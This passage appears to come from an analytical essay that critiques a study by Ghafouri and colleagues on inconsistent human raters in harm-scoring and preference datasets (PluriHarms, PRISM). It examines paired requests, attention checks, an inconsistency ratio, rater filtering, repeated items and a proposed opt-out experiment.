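PluriHarms had no identical requests, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs with similar meanings. They found only seven pairs and judged three of them equivalent:

| Subject of the pair | Average scores | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
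|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across all three pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons. One person scored one reactor request 100 and the other 0. In the remaining four pairs, one request was meant to be more harmful, such as a request for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat. In 7.9% of comparisons for those pairs, raters put the requests in the wrong order by more than 15 points.

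The slider noise in the earlier example would produce gaps of more than 30 points only about 3% of the time, so it cannot explain the results on the security and reactor pairs. But the requests in those pairs may not have been equivalent. One reactor request mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other mentioned maximising power output and suppressing automatic shutdown. Their average scores differed by 15 points, so raters as a group seem to have seen a difference between them.

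In the security pair, one request asked how to find weaknesses "without exploiting them". Ghafouri and colleagues treated this as only a difference in wording, but in a pair about self-injury they treated a similar phrase, about wanting to avoid the risks, as a real difference that should lower the score. Their case that the two security requests are equivalent is still stronger than their case for the reactor pair, because the security requests received almost the same average score.

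These two pairs account for 42 of the 47 large gaps, so a different choice of requests could greatly change the overall figure of 16.7%. In a follow-up survey of only 15 participants, two (about 13%) gave equivalent requests scores at least 15 points apart.

### Could the raters have been inattentive?

Ghafouri and colleagues reasonably argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistent ratings in PluriHarms. People who failed attention checks had been excluded, and the remaining raters clearly separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones. If they had been clicking without reading, they should have made mistakes on the easy requests too.

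The averages for the easy requests are weaker evidence than they seem. If 10% of scores were random and the rest averaged 97 on the harmful requests and 2 on the harmless ones, the overall averages would still be about 92 and 7.

The Goldman Sachs pair is a better test. Both requests deserve a score of about 6, and a random score would be more than 30 points away from that about 64% of the time. 5% of raters scored the two requests more than 30 points apart, so at most about 8% can have answered one of them at random. The same amount of random answering would produce gaps that large on the reactor pair for about 4% of raters, far below the 24% observed. The attention checks suggest a similarly low rate. If everyone lapsed equally often, 8 failures among 108 people would mean lapses on about 3% of items.

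Random clicking therefore explains little of the inconsistency, but skimming could explain more. A person who skims can still recognise a harmless question about a bank or an obvious request for help with a bombing, but might notice the word "alarms" in one reactor request and miss the part about suppressing shutdown in the other. Good scores on easy items don't rule out low effort. Passing an attention check may not either, because an instruction to move the slider to a certain range stands out among requests about crime and self-harm, and a skimmer may well notice it.

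Raters may also be inconsistent because they lack knowledge of the subject. Few people know what changing the boron level does inside a reactor. Someone who doesn't know has to guess the danger from the wording, however carefully they read.

Researchers could test these explanations by recording how long people spend on each request. They could also show raters both versions of a request side by side afterwards and ask whether they meant to score them differently. Someone who had skimmed would probably then correct the difference. Someone who lacked the knowledge to rate the request might make the scores equal without being any surer which score was right.

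### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested how the results of PluriHarms would change if a developer kept only the more consistent raters. They could not use repeated items, so they grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

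The ratio is near 1 when a rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across randomly chosen requests, and near 0 when the rater gives everything in the theme about the same score.

The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average. Removing the other half would therefore raise the average score by about 6.6 points. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65, so the less consistent raters were considerably more lenient.

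To see how this affected decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per request and counted the request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. In the main text, they report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the result for 18.6% of requests. But according to the appendix, 17 of the 150 requests (11%) changed when they used only the more consistent half of raters, and another 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to combine the two tests.

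Some of those flips would have happened anyway, because many PluriHarms requests are borderline and a different set of raters can easily tip the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many requests would flip after removing a random half of the raters, which would be a useful comparison.

When filtering flips a result, the new result isn't necessarily better. The requests have no agreed correct answer, so the majority after filtering may be more accurate or just stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

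The ratio may also not measure reliability. For example, two people might each score five requests about self-harm and five about office work. The first gives every self-harm request 90 and every office-work request 10, so the ratio is 0. The second gives scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 within each theme, so the ratio is about 1.

By this measure the first person is perfectly consistent, but the second may be reading more carefully, distinguishing a worried parent's question from a request for instructions. PluriHarms deliberately includes requests with different levels of harm, so a good rater's scores should vary within a theme. Judging by subject alone could also explain why the consistent raters were stricter, since many of the themes sound dangerous.

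Four of the seven pairs of similar requests offer a fairer test, because the researchers had already decided which request in each pair was more harmful. If the consistent raters ordered those pairs correctly more often than the other raters did, that would be some evidence that filtering improves the data.

### Who was inconsistent

Ghafouri and colleagues found no useful way to recruit consistent raters based on their background. In a model covering 97 of the PluriHarms raters, inconsistency had no statistically significant link to age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religion or several psychological traits. With so few people, the model could have missed small differences, though probably not large ones.

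Attention checks in surveys disproportionately remove young and less educated people, but filtering PluriHarms raters by inconsistency would probably leave their demographic mix much the same. The remaining raters would still be stricter than the full group, and a developer who checked only their ages and politics would not notice the change.

In the same model, about half of the variation in inconsistency that background did not explain came from differences between themes, and only about a tenth came from differences between raters. Removing individual raters is therefore a poor way to reduce inconsistency. Some of the variation between themes may reflect differences in how harmful the requests were, but a developer would probably learn more by looking for themes that produce inconsistent ratings than by looking for inconsistent raters.

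### Repeated items as a routine check

Deliberately repeating items would avoid many of the problems with PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. Repeating 5% of a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to the $5,000 cost.

They suggest repeating at least 15 to 20 comparisons per rater. Suppose a developer requires raters to make the same choice on at least 15 of 20 repeated comparisons. This cutoff would exclude about 98% of raters who pick at random, but also about 20% of fairly consistent raters who give the same answer 80% of the time.

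Repeating a comparison can't show why a rater's choice changed. The rater may have been tired, found the two outputs equally good or had no opinion. Repeats are therefore more useful for finding comparisons that many people answer inconsistently than for deciding which people to remove.

### Would an opt-out catch what the checks miss?

If some inconsistent answers come from attentive people with no preference, an opt-out might identify them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting raters answer "unsure" or "cannot judge" without penalty. In PRISM, participants could choose "N/A" when rating particular qualities of a model's answers, such as factual accuracy, but Kirk and colleagues describe no such option for the overall scores.

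An opt-out might catch non-attitudes that attention checks miss, but this hasn't been tested. People would have to recognise that they have no preference, and Krosnick doubts they can do this reliably. An opt-out also seems less likely to work for preferences constructed on the spot. A person who finds a reply balanced on Monday and evasive on Friday may feel sure both times and have no reason to opt out.

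An experiment with three sessions could test the hypothesis:

1. All raters take attention checks. The researchers then randomly give half of them a "cannot judge" button, so the button cannot affect who passes. Everyone can mark two answers as equally good, and skipping pays the same as answering.
2. A week later, everyone sees the same comparisons without either option and has to choose an answer.
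3. After another week, everyone chooses again, with the positions of the answers shuffled.

The researchers would look at raters who had passed the checks and used the opt-out button in the first session. If their later choices on the comparisons they had skipped matched each other only about half the time, they probably had no preference on those comparisons. If those choices matched as often as their choices on other comparisons, the button had been discarding real preferences.

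Comparing the groups with and without the button would be less informative. Suppose 15% of choices are coin flips and people repeat their real preferences 85% of the time. About 80% of repeated choices would then match. If the button removed two thirds of the coin flips and nothing else, that rate would rise only to 83%. Detecting that difference would take more than 2,000 repeated comparisons in each group. A few dozen skips would be enough to detect the difference between 50% on skipped comparisons and 83% on answered ones, or somewhat more if most came from the same few people.

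Researchers could still use the group without the button, along with planted errors, to check whether having the button makes people put less effort into the comparisons they do answer.
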